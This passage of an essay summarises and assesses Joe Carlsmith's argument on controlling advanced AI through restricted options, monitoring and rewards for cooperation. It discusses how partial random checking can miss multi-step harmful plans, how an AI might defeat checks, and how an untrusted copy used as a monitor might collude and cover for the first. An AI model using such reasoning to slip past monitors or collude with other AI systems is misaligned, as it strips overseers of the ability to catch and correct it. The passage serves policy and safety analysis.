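Carlsmith thinks closing off options gets harder as AI improves because of what he calls superhuman strategies, which humans couldn't have thought of in advance or couldn't recognise as they happened. The problem is worse when people can check only some of an AI's actions. If they check a random 10 per cent and a harmful plan takes 50 actions, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that they check none of the 50. If the plan takes five actions, the chance is 59 per cent. Checks may also come too late, and an AI may try to defeat them. Carlsmith considers limited and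 late checking the less fundamental problems, since more computing power can make automated checking fast and thorough.

Recognising superhuman strategies, by contrast, takes superhuman help. That help could come from AI systems that people have good reason to trust, or from untrusted ones. A second copy of the suspect AI, for example, would be an untrusted monitor and might cover for the first. Carlsmith describes ways to make such collusion harder but calls relying on them against a superintelligence "an extremely dicey game". His objection is the fifth condition applied to an enforcer that may share the agent's interests.

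He is more hopeful about systems that are highly useful but not yet superintelligent. Their strategies are more limited, and people may be able to recognise all of them. Offering rewards for cooperation also works best at this stage, since a dominant AI could take whatever people offered it. But people may not know what the AI wants, and the AI has to believe that they will keep their promise. He is wary of threatening AI systems with punishment, on moral and practical grounds.

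Carlsmith's plan is to rely for a while on restricting AI systems' options, use those systems' work to learn how to give AI safe motives, and have a mature science of motives by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. He would keep the restrictions even then, as a second layer, because blocking some of a superintelligence's options could change its decision even if people couldn't block them all.

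This position fits the evidence best of the three. External constraints have worked for decades against capable agents when enforcers could understand what those agents might do, but the record contains no cases of agents whose plans nobody could recognise. Carlsmith's claim about superintelligence is still an argument rather than a finding, but it identifies the step where the comparison with firms fails.

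Carlsmith's plan depends on timing. Someone has to notice when AI is about to outgrow its restrictions, and METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold. If AI progress continues at twice its former speed, research that seemed to have four years has two, and a science of AI motives may not be ready by then. If it isn't, his argument becomes a reason not to build a superintelligence yet. Developers have weakened their own promises to pause, so making them wait would require an external constraint on the companies, most obviously limits on their access to chips.
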